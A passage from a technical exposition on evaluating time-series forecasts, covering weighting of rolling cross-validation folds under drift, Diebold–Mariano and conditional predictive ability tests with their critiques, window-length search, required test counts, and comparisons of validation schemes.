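| Geometric, ρ = 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Last fold only | 0.12 | 1 |

As the batch size B grows, the noise term shrinks in proportion to 1/√B, but the drift terms do not change. It is therefore better to concentrate the weight on recent folds when batches are large and to spread it over more folds when they are small.

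For the shop with w = 365 and a stride of 28 days, the half-life rule gives each fold 2^(−28/365), or 0.95, times the weight of the one after it. The newest of the 22 test windows gets 7.5% of the weight and the oldest 2.5%, compared with 4.5% each under equal weights. The rule changes the average only a little here because the training window is long relative to the test period.

### A simulation with a gradual change

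Baranovski simulated an outcome that depends on four features, and which feature is most useful changes slowly over time. Feature 4 is best in the last 10 periods, feature 3 from 10 to 30 periods back, feature 2 from 30 to 50, and feature 1 before that. Each period has ten observations, and each fold trains on five periods and tests on one. Each of the four candidate models is a regression on a single feature.

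With a record of 160 periods, 105 of the 155 test windows fall in the time when feature 1 was best. Equal weights therefore lead the forecaster to select feature 1, although it is nearly useless by the time of deployment. Every ratio ρ below 1 did better than equal weights. The excess error was lowest for ρ between 0.7 and 0.8, where it was a third of the excess error from using the last fold alone. The last fold has only ten observations, so feature 1 or 2 sometimes scored best on it by chance. At ρ = 0.9, the older folds still had enough weight that the forecaster chose feature 3 a third of the time.

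The order was different on a short record of ten periods. Equal weights had an excess error of 0.023, compared with 0.066 for the last fold alone, because feature 4 was the best choice throughout the test period and averaging only removed noise.

### Earnings: one lasting change

The earnings data come from a US household survey covering 1975 to 2025. The candidates predict a full-time worker's log hourly wage from education, sex, age, race and Hispanic origin, or marital status. Baranovski treated each year's 8,000 to 15,000 workers as the whole population, which makes the true excess error computable. He then ran cross-validation on random samples of B workers a year, with five-year training windows and one-year test windows.

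The best predictor is sex until 1982 and education from 1983. Every weighting selected the wrong predictor in 1983, because no test window yet included a year in which education was better. With 2,000 workers a year, using only the last fold led to the earliest switch to education, and its excess error stayed below 0.0025 afterwards. The half-life rule switched in 1988 and equal weights in 1990. The excess error for equal weights peaked at 0.012 in 1987, about 4% of the typical squared error of 0.28. The delay was long partly because education's lead was only 0.005 in 1983 and grew to 0.02 by 1990, so the first test windows in which education was better did little to offset those in which sex was better.

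With 100 workers a year or fewer, the last fold's excess error was three to four times that of the half-life rule. Baranovski also varied the training length. The table gives the average excess error for 1986 to 2025, multiplied by 1,000. Excess error is measured against the best configuration for each training length, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Training years | Workers a year | Last fold | ρ = 0.8 | Equal weights |
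|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 17.6 | 7.6 | 15.9 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 50 | 11.8 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 50 | 11.1 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Equal weights seem almost harmless with ten training years, probably largely because of when the tests take place. The first fold then trains on 1975 to 1984 and tests on 1985, so no test window dates from before the change, whereas seven do with one training year.

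All the evidence here comes from a single change. Baranovski also moved the first deployment year from 1990 to 1981 after learning when the change happened, but before comparing the weights. That was necessary to see how quickly each method reacted, but it means the averages include a period in which old folds were known to be misleading.

### Flight delays: changes that do not last

For US flights from 2010 to 2025, each candidate predicts arrival delay from one variable: departure hour, carrier, origin, destination or day of the week. Departure hour is the best predictor in 137 of the 186 deployment months. In the other 49, another predictor leads by a median of 3.3 squared minutes, compared with total errors of 355 to 1,452. Those 49 months fall into 21 spells, 18 of which lasted one or two months.

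With 2,000 flights a month, weighting all folds equally selected departure hour every time. Using only the last fold selected whatever had done best in the latest month, which was usually the wrong choice by the next month. Using only the last fold did worse than equal weights in every month from December to June, and did better only in September and October, when departure hour loses its summer lead.

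Equal weights were the best of the three options at 250 or more flights a month. The last fold's average disadvantage fell from 5.6 squared minutes at 250 flights to 1.1 at 2,000 and 0.56 at 10,000. It was still 0.35 with every flight in the test month included, so more data could not eliminate it. The half-life rule was close to the best ratio at 2,000 or more flights, but at 250 its excess error was 2.4 times that of the best ratio.

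With 100 flights or fewer a month, all three options had much larger excess errors. The models for departure hour, carrier and airports estimate an average for each of 19 to 31 groups, and five months of such small samples provide too little data to do this well. At 25 flights a month, equal weights therefore led to the day-of-week model, which has only seven groups, about 97% of the time. Baranovski's measure counts this as a mistake because it assumes unlimited training data for each model. A forecaster with only 125 flights to train on might be right to prefer the smaller model.

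### Letting the data decide how far back to look

Han and colleagues give full weight to a recent stretch of test results and none to anything older, and choose the length of the stretch from the data. To assess one model, the forecaster computes its average loss ēⱼ over the latest j periods, for every possible j. The algorithm then weighs two quantities. The first is an allowance for noise,

V(j) = vⱼ√(2 ln(2/δ)/nⱼ) + 8M ln(2/δ)/(3(nⱼ − 1)),

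where nⱼ is the number of losses in the stretch, vⱼ is their standard deviation and M is the range of possible losses. The second is an estimate of the bias from old data. It compares the average over j periods with the average over every shorter stretch i and subtracts both noise allowances:

Bias(j) = max over i ≤ j of |ēⱼ − ēᵢ| − V(j) − V(i), or zero if this is negative.

A disagreement that noise could explain counts as no bias. The algorithm picks the j with the smallest V(j) + Bias(j) and reports ēⱼ.

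As an example, take eight periods with 100 losses each and a standard deviation of 1 within each period. The average losses, from newest to oldest, are 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 and then four times 1.0. In their experiments, Han and colleagues set δ to 0.1 and dropped the second part of V by setting M to zero. With these settings, the results are:

| Latest periods used | Average loss | Noise allowance | Estimated bias | Sum |
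|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.10 | 0.245 | 0 | 0.245 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.123 | 0 | 0.123 |
| 5 | 1.80 | 0.118 | 0 | 0.118 |
| 6 | 1.67 | 0.111 | 0.100 | 0.211 |
| 8 | 1.50 | 0.097 | 0.280 | 0.377 |

The algorithm uses five periods and returns 1.8. One of those periods is from before the change, and the algorithm includes it because a difference of 0.2 is still within the noise allowance. With 400 losses per period, the allowances would halve, and the algorithm would stop at four periods and return 2.0.

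Han and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error of the estimate is within a constant and a logarithmic factor of the best achievable trade-off between bias and noise. If the expected loss changes by at most Δ per period and each period supplies one loss, the best stretch has a length of order Δ^(−2/3) and the error is of order Δ^(1/3). For Δ = 0.001, that is about 100 periods and an error of 0.1, ignoring constants. The algorithm achieves this rate without needing Δ as an input. But the constants are large. In the full statement, with 100 periods and 90% confidence, the bias part is multiplied by about 27. The guarantee also requires the term that was left out of the experiments.

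Han and colleagues' method has an advantage over Baranovski's bound because it measures changes in the losses instead of changes in the data. In the earlier example, sales rose by 0.1 units a day and the forecasting error stayed the same. The distribution of daily sales moves by 0.04 in total variation each day, so Baranovski's drift terms would reach their cap for test windows more than about 25 days older than the final training window. Those windows are still a good guide to the error, and Han and colleagues' method could use them.

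### Comparing models in pairs

To choose between two models, Han and colleagues apply the same algorithm to the difference between their losses on each observation. In the earlier case where method B is always worse than A by 0.2, the difference is stable even though the losses change, so the algorithm can use the whole past. If B's error instead goes from 1.5 to 2.5, the difference changes sign and only the recent windows are relevant.

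With more than two candidates, Han and colleagues run a knockout tournament, pairing up the models and keeping the winner of each pair until one remains. This takes m − 1 comparisons for m models. Because each pair can use a different stretch of the past, A may beat B and B beat C while C beats A, so the winner can depend on how the models are paired. Their proof for the tournament also requires that the predictors' distribution stay constant and that only the outcome's dependence on them change. Capponi and colleagues removed this requirement, and their ATOMS procedure, described earlier, has a tighter guarantee when there are many candidates.

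Han and colleagues compared the tournament with selection on fixed stretches of 1 to 256 periods. The mean was constant in two of their simulations. In the other two, it went through large jumps, a smooth cycle, a stable stretch and then random steps. The table shows the average excess error, except for the Dubai apartment prices, where it shows the mean squared error.

| Data | Adaptive | 1 period | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
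|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant mean, low noise | 0.015 | 0.043 | 0.025 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Constant mean, high noise | 1.293 | 4.117 | 2.572 | 1.396 | 1.015 | 0.982 |
| Changing mean, low noise | 0.139 | 0.157 | 0.171 | 0.539 | 1.034 | 1.067 |
| Changing mean, high noise | 2.052 | 4.425 | 2.934 | 1.920 | 1.771 | 1.784 |
| Share of deep-learning papers (× 1,000) | 2.4 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
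| Dubai apartment prices | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.069 | 0.071 | 0.091 | 0.095 |

The adaptive method is best in only one row, the changing mean with low noise. A fixed stretch of 64 periods beats it in four of the six rows, but is more than seven times worse for the changing mean with low noise and clearly worse for apartment prices. The adaptive method therefore protects against a badly chosen stretch, but does moderately worse when a long stretch would have been right. With a constant mean and high noise, its excess error is 32% above the lowest.

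These experiments are also somewhat easier than forecasting, because Han and colleagues select a model for the current period using test data from that period. A forecaster has no test data from the period being forecast.

A later method treats the sequence of losses as a noisy signal and smooths it with wavelets, which represent a signal as a sum of short patterns. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2025) compared it with Han and colleagues' method on the apartment prices, using 1% or 5% of each month's sales for validation. The wavelet method did better, especially when validation data were scarce. Step-shaped wavelets worked better than smooth ones, probably because the prices changed abruptly.

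### Dependence, loose bounds and the choice of decay rate

The guarantees of Baranovski and of Han and colleagues assume independent observations, which forecasters of a single series rarely have. Baranovski's experiments create this independence artificially by drawing workers or flights at random with replacement from each period. Real flights on the same day share weather and airports, so 2,000 of them may contain much less information than 2,000 independent ones. Weights chosen for the apparent sample size would then favor recent folds too heavily.

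Capponi and colleagues allow dependence between periods only through an underlying state, such as the condition of the economy, and require the data to be independent given that state. *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence* (2026) goes further for a related problem, choosing how many recent observations to use in setting prediction intervals. Its method tries several numbers and keeps the one with the best Winkler score on held-out data. This score is the width of the interval plus a penalty when the outcome falls outside. A 90% interval from 90 to 110 has a width of 20, and an outcome of 113 adds a penalty of 20 × 3 = 60, for a score of 80. The paper proves that choosing the number this way preserves the optimality guarantee. A similar result for fold weights would require new proofs for Baranovski's noise and estimation terms, but the drift terms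 would stay the same.

The bounds are also far too loose for calculating weights. In the earnings data, M is about 11.2. With 2,000 workers a year, five candidates and 95% confidence, the noise term for the last fold alone is 0.78, almost three times the squared error of a typical model. Baranovski reports that the noise terms are about 200 times the observed excess error. The bounds are even looser for a typical time series, which has only one observation per period. With five candidates, the noise term then exceeds M unless the forecaster spreads the weight over at least ten folds, even if nothing drifts.

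Minimising the bound over the weights is computationally easy because the problem is convex. But the solution depends on L and α, which nobody knows in practice. Baranovski uses the bound only to see which way the weights should move as the batch size or the drift changes.

No single value of ρ suits every series. In hindsight, the best value was near 0 for earnings with 2,000 workers a year and near 1 for flights with 250 or more a month. The half-life rule avoids the worst outcomes in both cases, but it sets ρ by the training length, which may have little to do with how quickly the ranking of models changes. A forecaster could instead choose ρ by checking which value would have selected the best models at earlier origins. If the values come from a small list fixed in advance, the extra noise in the bound grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. But a short record would still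 contain few changes to learn from.

### When old conditions return

If conditions recur, age is the wrong measure of a test's relevance. A test from last winter may be a better guide to this winter than one from last month. Baranovski's bound can account for this if we replace the time between two periods with the distance between their states, such as their positions in the yearly cycle. But even a perfect match does not remove the bound's drift terms. Suppose the cycle repeats exactly and the forecaster trains on February to June to predict July. Last year's fold for the same months reproduces the whole situation, but its drift terms still add up to 4Mq, because the proof compares July with the months used for training.

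Weighting by season did not help with flight delays. Baranovski used only test windows from the same calendar month as the forecast. Without sampling noise, the excess error was 1.20 squared minutes, versus 1.22 for equal weights. With 2,000 flights a month, the seasonal scheme's excess error rose to 1.47 because it uses only one fold in twelve. When a predictor other than departure hour led in a given month, it led again in that month the next year only 12% of the time.

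Recessions recur at irregular intervals. In the industry-returns experiment of Capponi and colleagues, the best fixed stretch of test results for selecting models in the 1990 recession was the latest 32 months. In the 2008 crisis, it was the whole past, which gave an R² of 0.039, compared with −0.001 for the latest 32 months. They suggest that the long record included earlier crises that resembled 2008 more closely than the months just before it. The long record may also have helped by averaging out the extreme noise of crisis data. The method of Han and colleagues always uses an unbroken recent stretch, so it can't skip the calm years between two crises.

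Modelling the regimes explicitly is possible but requires a lot of data. Capponi and colleagues also fitted a model that switches between two states, each with its own linear relation. Its R² was −0.026 over the full period and −0.441 in the 1990 recession, when it had less than three years of data to estimate the states and the effects of 129 predictors.

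## Testing whether one model forecasts better than another

When two methods forecast the same test windows, one will almost always have a lower average error, if only by luck. A significance test estimates how often luck alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. The usual formulas assume independent errors, but forecast errors are often dependent, and the methods re-estimate their coefficients as the test proceeds.

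### The Diebold–Mariano statistic

The standard test comes from a 1995 paper by Diebold and Mariano. For each forecast origin, let d be method A's loss minus method B's, such as the difference between their squared errors. With K origins, the statistic is

DM = d̄ / √(V/K), with V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + …).

Here d̄ is the average difference, γ₀ is the variance of the differences, and γⱼ is the covariance between differences j origins apart. If the two methods are equally accurate and K is large, DM roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

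Suppose two methods, A and B, forecast three days ahead from 12 successive daily origins, and the differences are 3, 4, 3, 1, −1, −2, −1, 1, 3, 4, 2 and 1. Their average is 1.5 in favour of B, and their variance is 3.75. If the forecaster treats the differences as independent, the standard error is 0.56 and the DM statistic is 2.68, so B appears clearly better.

But forecasts made one or two days apart overlap, so their errors are correlated. Here γ₁ is 2.56 and γ₂ is 0.13, so V is 9.13, the standard error is 0.87 and DM is only 1.72. The difference is no longer significant. (Twelve tests are too few to trust the normal distribution, but the correction works the same way with more.)

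The sum for V usually stops at γ with subscript H − 1, because the errors of good H-step forecasts are uncorrelated beyond that distance. *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017) shows that this estimate of V is often negative for multi-step forecasts in small samples, and a negative estimate gives no standard error. A common solution is to give the covariances weights that decline with distance. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3 in the example, DM is 1.93. The bandwidth is the distance at which the weights reach zero, which is three origins here.

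### The better model or the better method

In the earlier regression example, the model with 20 predictors is better than the one with two if the forecaster knows the true coefficients, but worse if the forecaster must estimate them from 50 observations. Each comparison has its own theory of testing.

West's 1996 theory compares the models at their true parameter values. Error in estimating those values can add to the variance of the measured difference, by an amount that depends on K/w and on how the forecaster re-estimates the model. West and McCracken (1995), in *Regression-Based Tests of Predictive Ability*, worked out this amount for rolling windows and for models fitted only once. When K equals the initial training length, the variance of the estimates gets a weight of 1 for a model fitted once, 0.67 for a rolling window and 0.61 for an expanding one. The extra variance disappears if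 the test period is short relative to the training window, or if the forecaster fits two models, neither of which contains the other, by least squares and scores them by squared error.

If one model contains the other and the larger model's extra predictors are useless, both make identical forecasts at the true parameter values. The differences between their forecast errors are then all zero, so the normal approximation fails. Clark and McCracken instead obtain critical values by simulating many artificial series from the smaller model and calculating the test statistic on each.

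*Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (Giacomini and White, 2006) compares forecasts as they would be made in practice, including the estimation noise. In the 2003 working paper, Giacomini and White count the estimation procedure and the training window as parts of the forecasting method, because a good model with badly estimated coefficients can forecast poorly.

A test can examine whether two forecasting methods are equally accurate unconditionally or conditionally. Equal unconditional accuracy means that the expected difference in their losses is zero. Equal conditional accuracy means that nobody can predict which method will do better from the information available when the forecast is made. Suppose calm and volatile months are equally common, and method A's loss is lower by 1 in calm months while method B's is lower by 1 in volatile months. The methods are then equally accurate unconditionally.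 If a forecaster can recognise volatile months in advance, however, the methods are not equally accurate conditionally, and the forecaster should use B in those months and A in the others.

Diebold wrote in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (2015) that the 1995 Diebold-Mariano test was meant for comparing forecasts, not models. He recommends comparing models with simpler procedures that use the full sample.

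### Why the training window has to stay bounded

Suppose a series has a constant mean μ and independent noise of variance 1. Method A always predicts zero, and method B predicts the average of its n training observations. Their MSFEs are 1 + μ² and 1 + 1/n, so the expected difference is μ² − 1/n. With μ = 0.2, the methods are equally accurate at n = 25.

With a rolling window of 25, the expected difference is zero at every origin, so a longer series provides more evidence on the same hypothesis. With an expanding window, the difference grows from zero at 25 observations to 0.03 at 100 and 0.0375 at 400, so there is no single difference to test. As the estimation noise vanishes, the comparison becomes West's. Giacomini and White therefore require the training window to stay below a fixed limit however long the series is. This is a formal reason to use a rolling window instead of an expanding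 one.

However, this reason concerns only the validity of the test. In this example, B forecasts more accurately with an expanding window. Clark and McCracken also developed a test that compares accuracy with estimated coefficients and allows expanding windows, but it only covers pairs of linear models where one contains the other. They assume that the effect of the extra predictors shrinks as the training data grow, so that the smaller model's bias stays in balance with the larger model's estimation noise.

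### McCracken's objections

Giacomini and White also allowed for models that the forecaster fits once and never updates. McCracken (2019), in a note also titled *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, shows that the unconditional test is invalid for such models.

Suppose method B estimates the mean from the first 25 observations and then keeps that estimate. If the estimate is 0.2, B will beat A by 0.04 on average in all later forecasts. If it is 0.5, B will lose by 0.05. Over many possible series the gains and losses cancel out, so the methods are equally accurate by Giacomini and White's definition. But in any one series, more forecasts only give a more precise measure of the gain or loss from that one estimate. In McCracken's simulations, a test that should reject equal accuracy 5% of the time did so 15% of the time with 25 forecasts and 70% with 1,000. Such a rejection can be correct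 for the fitted coefficients but is weak evidence about the method that produced them.

McCracken (2020), in *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability*, uses a counterexample of this kind against Diebold as well. Diebold claimed that the statistic must be approximately normal if the loss differences have a constant mean and constant covariances. The loss differences in the example meet these conditions, but those far apart in time remain correlated because they all depend on the same estimate.

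With a rolling window, the test is valid but V is hard to estimate. Neighbouring training windows share w − 1 observations, so even one-step loss differences can be correlated up to w − 1 origins apart. Including all these covariances requires a very large bandwidth, and a short test period gives poor estimates of them. McCracken instead used short bandwidths, from three for 25 test forecasts to seven for 1,000. For one-step forecasts, the test then wrongly rejected equal accuracy 3 to 9% of the time, so leaving out the distant covariances did little harm. For 12-step forecasts, it wrongly rejected equal accuracy 18 to 20% of the time with 25 test forecasts and 5 to 7% with 1,000.

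The test also often misses small differences. When B's rolling window is lengthened from 25 to 75, its true MSFE is about 2.6% lower than A's. The test detected this difference 41% of the time with 1,000 tests, but only 5% with 175, which is no better than chance.

Neither Giacomini nor Diebold seems to have published a direct reply, and later work added to the criticism. Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, argue that, for practical purposes, the conditional hypothesis cannot hold. Under squared error, forecasts of 100 and 110 have the same expected loss only if the expected outcome is exactly 105. For rolling forecasts, the process would have to follow the forecaster's estimation errors. McCracken constructed such a process for methods A and B. It is an autoregression on the last w values with every coefficient equal to 1/(2w),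 so its behaviour depends on the training length the forecaster happens to choose.

Zhu and Timmermann also found that the unconditional test can reject too often when the noise is skewed. In one simulation with w = 10 and 200 tests, the false rejection rate was still 15% after correcting for serial correlation. They reduced it to 5% by dividing the loss differences into blocks and running an ordinary t-test on the block averages. In the example with 12 differences, four blocks of three have averages of 3.33, −0.67, 1 and 2.33. The t-statistic is 1.73, below the critical value of 3.18 for four blocks. Zhu and Timmermann used only two blocks, which raises the critical value to 12.7, so their version would detect only very consistent differences.

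### Trying many window lengths

Comparing training lengths to find the most accurate one is a normal part of tuning, but testing two models at many lengths and reporting the most favourable result as if it were the only one makes false findings more likely. Rossi and Inoue simulated this for two equally good models with 200 observations. At a nominal 5% level, trying every length from 30 to 170 produced a false finding 17.5% of the time, and trying five lengths did so 12.9% of the time. Five independent tests would give 23%, but the results for different lengths are correlated. The rate rises with more data, to about 26% in very large samples.

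Their solution is to calculate the statistic for every window length from 15% to 85% of the series and adjust the critical value for the search. The largest absolute value must then exceed 2.75 instead of 1.96. Alternatively, the test can use the average absolute value, which must exceed 1.74 and so requires evidence across many window lengths. These critical values apply when neither model is a special case of the other.

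Searching over lengths can also reveal an advantage that a single poorly chosen length would miss. When one model was better only during the first 120 of 200 observations, a test with w = 160 detected the advantage 4% of the time, because its test period began after the advantage had ended. The test using the largest value across the lengths searched detected it 30% of the time. An ordinary test with w = 20 would have detected it 69% of the time, but a researcher could not have known to choose that length.

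For Giacomini and White's hypothesis, Rossi and Inoue use the smallest absolute value instead. Methods A and B above are equally accurate only at w = 25, so rejecting equal accuracy at another window length would not rule out equal accuracy at w = 25.

Rossi and Inoue applied their tests to monthly exchange rates from 1973 to 2008. Economists have long struggled to build models that forecast exchange rates better than a random walk, which predicts no change. Rossi and Inoue tested two economic models. The first uses the difference in interest rates between two countries. The second uses differences in inflation and economic output, following the Taylor rule for how central banks set interest rates. The table shows the number of currencies for which each test found significant predictive ability at the 5% level.

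| Test | Interest rates (8 currencies) | Taylor rule (9 currencies) |
|---|---|---|
| Single window of 120 months | 2 | 2 |
| Largest value over all windows | 6 | 7 |
| Average value over all windows | 1 | 3 |

The evidence was strongest for short windows, which Rossi and Inoue attribute to relationships that change over time. But a forecaster in 1990 would not have known which window to choose. The statistic addresses West's question of whether the economic model adds information once estimation noise is set aside, so a significant result does not show that the model had a lower MSFE than the random walk. Rossi and Inoue also warn that testing many combinations of country and model is a form of search.

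### When the better model changes

The average difference can be zero even when each model is better for part of the period. Suppose model A is better by an average of 0.4 in the first 100 tests and model B by an average of 0.4 in the next 100, and the differences are independent with a standard deviation of 1 around those averages. The DM statistic is then about 4 in absolute value for each half, but about zero for the whole period.

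*Forecast comparisons in unstable environments* (Giacomini and Rossi, 2010) proposes a fluctuation test, which calculates the statistic on a moving stretch of tests and plots its path. With stretches of 100 tests, the path in the example runs from about −4 to 4. The null hypothesis is that the methods are equally accurate throughout, and the critical value is higher than 1.96 because the procedure examines many stretches. The forecaster chooses the length of the stretch. Krueger's implementation in R allows 10% to 90% of the test period and defaults to 50%. Shorter stretches can locate a reversal more precisely, but their averages are noisier. Giacomini and Rossi also propose a one-time reversal test for a single lasting switch.

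*Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities* (Martins and Perron, 2015) suggests applying standard break tests to the loss differences instead.

The ordinary DM test is also more likely to miss a real average difference when the expected difference changes over time. The estimate of V treats this change as persistent noise, which inflates the standard error. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu prove in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments* that the test's false rejection rate under these conditions falls to zero in large samples.

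A reversal can occur without a change in either model's coefficients. Rossi (2022), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, points out that parameter breaks are neither necessary nor sufficient for forecasting performance to change. For example, a predictor with a constant coefficient of 0.2 lowers the MSFE by 0.04 when its variance is 1 and by 0.16 when its variance is 4. If estimating the coefficient adds 0.1 to the MSFE, including the predictor makes forecasts worse in the first case and better in the second.

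### How many tests a 20% improvement needs

Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, simulated pairs of forecast error series with equal variances to find how large a difference can arise by chance. The table converts the results for normally distributed errors into the smallest reduction in MSFE that is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test.

| Correlation between the methods' errors | Serial correlation | 20 tests | 40 | 80 | 160 |
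|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 54% | 41% | 31% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 49% | 37% | 28% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 29% | 21% | 15% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 34% | 26% | 19% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 51% | 45% | 37% | 29% |

If the two methods' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a 20% improvement needs about 160 test forecasts to be statistically significant. If the correlation is 0.9, 40 to 80 are enough unless the errors are also strongly correlated over time. Ashley concludes that a forecaster typically needs more than 100.

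Even these numbers are too low for planning a comparison, because when the true improvement equals the threshold, the measured improvement will fall short of it about half the time. If the errors are normal and have no serial correlation, an 80% chance of detecting a true 20% improvement requires about 500(1 − ρ²) tests, where ρ is the correlation between the two methods' errors. This is about 370 tests when ρ is 0.5 and 95 when ρ is 0.9.

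Ashley's example with real data uses a rolling window of 64 quarters to forecast growth in the Dow Jones share index. Over 96 quarterly forecasts, a simple time-series model had a mean squared forecast error 16% lower than that of a no-change forecast. The Diebold-Mariano test gave a p-value of 0.06, so even with 24 years of forecasts, the improvement fell just short of significance at the 5% level.

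A single unusual observation can also make a short test look conclusive. In a comparison of two models of US wheat consumption over 16 quarters, one had a 19% lower MSFE, and the difference was significant at levels from 0.3% to 3%. Without one extreme quarter, the reduction fell to 15% and the typical significance level rose to 8%.

If a series changes, the difference between two methods may disappear before there are enough tests to detect it. With monthly data, 160 one-step tests cover more than 13 years. With its 22 separate 28-day windows, the shop could detect only very large differences at the final step. If it has to choose a method now, it can pick the one with the lower average error, but a small lead is weak evidence for replacing a method that already works.

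## Comparison with expanding windows, single splits and shuffled cross-validation

To compare testing schemes, researchers hide the last part of a series and use each scheme to estimate the model's forecast error from the earlier part. They then fit the model on all of the earlier part, forecast the hidden part and subtract the actual error from the estimate. A negative difference means that the scheme was too optimistic. In these experiments, shuffled cross-validation estimates the error well on stationary series and badly on many series that change. A single split, which tests the model only on the end of the earlier part, tends to do the reverse.

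### Stationary series

*On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation* (Bergmeir and Benítez, 2012) compared cross-validation with a single split on synthetic and real stationary series. Cross-validation gave more robust estimates, and the paper found no practical harm from the dependence between observations. It still recommended blocked cross-validation, which cuts the series into k consecutive blocks without shuffling. Each block serves once as the test set while the model trains on all the others, including later ones.

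Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) showed in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* that ordinary shuffling is valid provided that the series is stationary and the model is purely autoregressive (predicting each value only from a fixed number of past values) and leaves uncorrelated errors.

Under these conditions, the analyst turns the series into a table in which each row contains one outcome and the p values before it, then assigns whole rows to folds at random. The rows overlap, since the outcome in one row is a predictor in the next. But a model whose only predictors are past values can't use the value at time 51 to predict the value at time 50, and the noise in the training rows doesn't help predict the noise in the test row. Predicting an outcome from the middle of the series is therefore about as hard as predicting the next value.

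A model with too few past values breaks the last condition. With leave-one-out cross-validation on 50 observations from the autoregression with φ = 0.8, the estimated and true forecast errors of a model with one past value are both about 1.02. A model that always predicts the training mean has an expected squared error of 2.79 for the next observation, but cross-validation gives 2.42. This estimate is 13% too low because the training mean includes neighbours on both sides of the test point.

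Hewamalage and colleagues suggest checking the out-of-sample errors with the Ljung–Box test, which detects leftover correlation. Passing the test doesn't make shuffling suitable for every model. Recurrent neural networks carry an internal state from one observation to the next, so gaps cause the same problem for them as for exponential smoothing.

Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo also simulated 1,000 series of 200 observations from each of three stationary processes. Cross-validation was systematically more accurate than a single split when the model was correctly specified. Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, objected that cross-validation used several tests and the single split only one. They repeated the simulation with eleven schemes, including time-ordered tests in ten blocks. For an autoregression with three past values, the time-ordered block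 tests had the best average ranks. For a moving-average process, where each value depends on the latest shocks, cross-validation was best and the block tests were worst. So even for stationary series, cross-validation outperforms several time-ordered tests less consistently than it outperforms one.

### Eight schemes under controlled change

Schnaubelt's simulations, whose rolling-window results appear earlier, compared eight validation schemes on series with a known kind and amount of change. Each series had 8,000 observations for estimation and 2,000 held out. The series were autoregressions on up to five past values, and the main model was a linear regression on five past values.

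In each of ten rounds, the rolling window trained on 3,200 observations and tested on the next 480. The expanding window used the same test blocks, but its training set grew from 3,200 to 7,520 observations. A second expanding scheme scored each model on all the later estimation data, as Armstrong and Grohman did. All forecasts were one step ahead, and each model stayed fixed throughout its test block.

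The table shows the average squared miss for linear regression, multiplied by 10,000. Error is again measured as the share of variance left unexplained, so a value of 9.4 corresponds to a typical miss of 0.031 in that share. A third type of cross-validation, which leaves gaps around the test blocks, gave almost the same results as the blocked version.

| Scheme | Observations tested | Stationary | Coefficients shrink by 10% | Coefficients drift randomly | Coefficients follow a cycle |
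|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled cross-validation | 8,000 | 3.1 | 19.0 | 261 | 27.7 |
| Blocked cross-validation | 8,000 | 3.2 | 16.7 | 224 | 26.5 |
| Rolling window | 4,800 | 3.6 | 9.4 | 162 | 30.1 |
| Expanding window | 4,800 | 3.5 | 9.4 | 158 | 30.1 |
| Expanding, all later data | 4,800 | 4.2 | 8.5 | 120 | 33.9 |
| Single split, last 30% | 2,400 | 4.6 | 8.8 | 143 | 42.8 |
| Single split, last 10% | 800 | 8.7 | 11.9 | 94 | 48.7 |

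Shuffled cross-validation is the best scheme for the stationary series and the worst for random drift, while holding out the last 10% is the worst for the stationary series and the best for random drift.

In the stationary column, the differences come almost entirely from the number of observations each scheme tests. For every scheme except the one that scores later observations repeatedly, the squared misses closely fit 0.5(1/N + 1/2,000), where N is the number of observations tested. The second term arises because the "actual" error is itself an average over only 2,000 hidden observations. Because of this term, even a perfect estimate of the expected error would have had a squared miss of about 2.5, compared with 3.1 for shuffled cross-validation.

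### The date of the tests

The approximation introduced earlier, which separates a loss of predictability from the penalty for an outdated φ, helps explain why the order changes. Suppose φ falls steadily from 0.80 to 0.72 over 10,000 observations. With the same splits as in the simulation, the approximation gives these estimates of the unexplained share, 1 − R²:

| Scheme | Middle of the tested data | Unexplained share |
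|---|---|---|
| Shuffled cross-validation | 4,000 | 0.410 |
| Rolling window | 5,600 | 0.430 |
| Expanding window | 5,600 | 0.430 |
| Single split, last 30% | 6,800 | 0.445 |
| Single split, last 10% | 7,600 | 0.455 |
| Actual error on the hidden data | 9,000 | 0.472 |

The estimate gets closer to the actual error as the tests get later. Nearly all of the remaining gap arises because the series was more predictable when the tests took place. Schnaubelt partly attributes the success of time-ordered schemes to the shorter distance between their training and test data, but that distance hardly matters in this example. The error from outdated coefficients, (φ_test − φ_train)², is below 0.002 in every row, and the error from estimating φ is smaller still.

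With stronger change, recent tests gain a larger advantage. The bias grows roughly in proportion to the change, so its square grows much faster than the noise from having few tests. Schnaubelt varied the total fall in the coefficients from zero to almost 30% and found three ranges:

- With a fall of less than about 6%, all the schemes except the single split had similar squared misses.
- Between 6% and 18%, the time-ordered schemes with several tests were the most accurate.
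- Above 18%, a single split on the last 10% was the most accurate.

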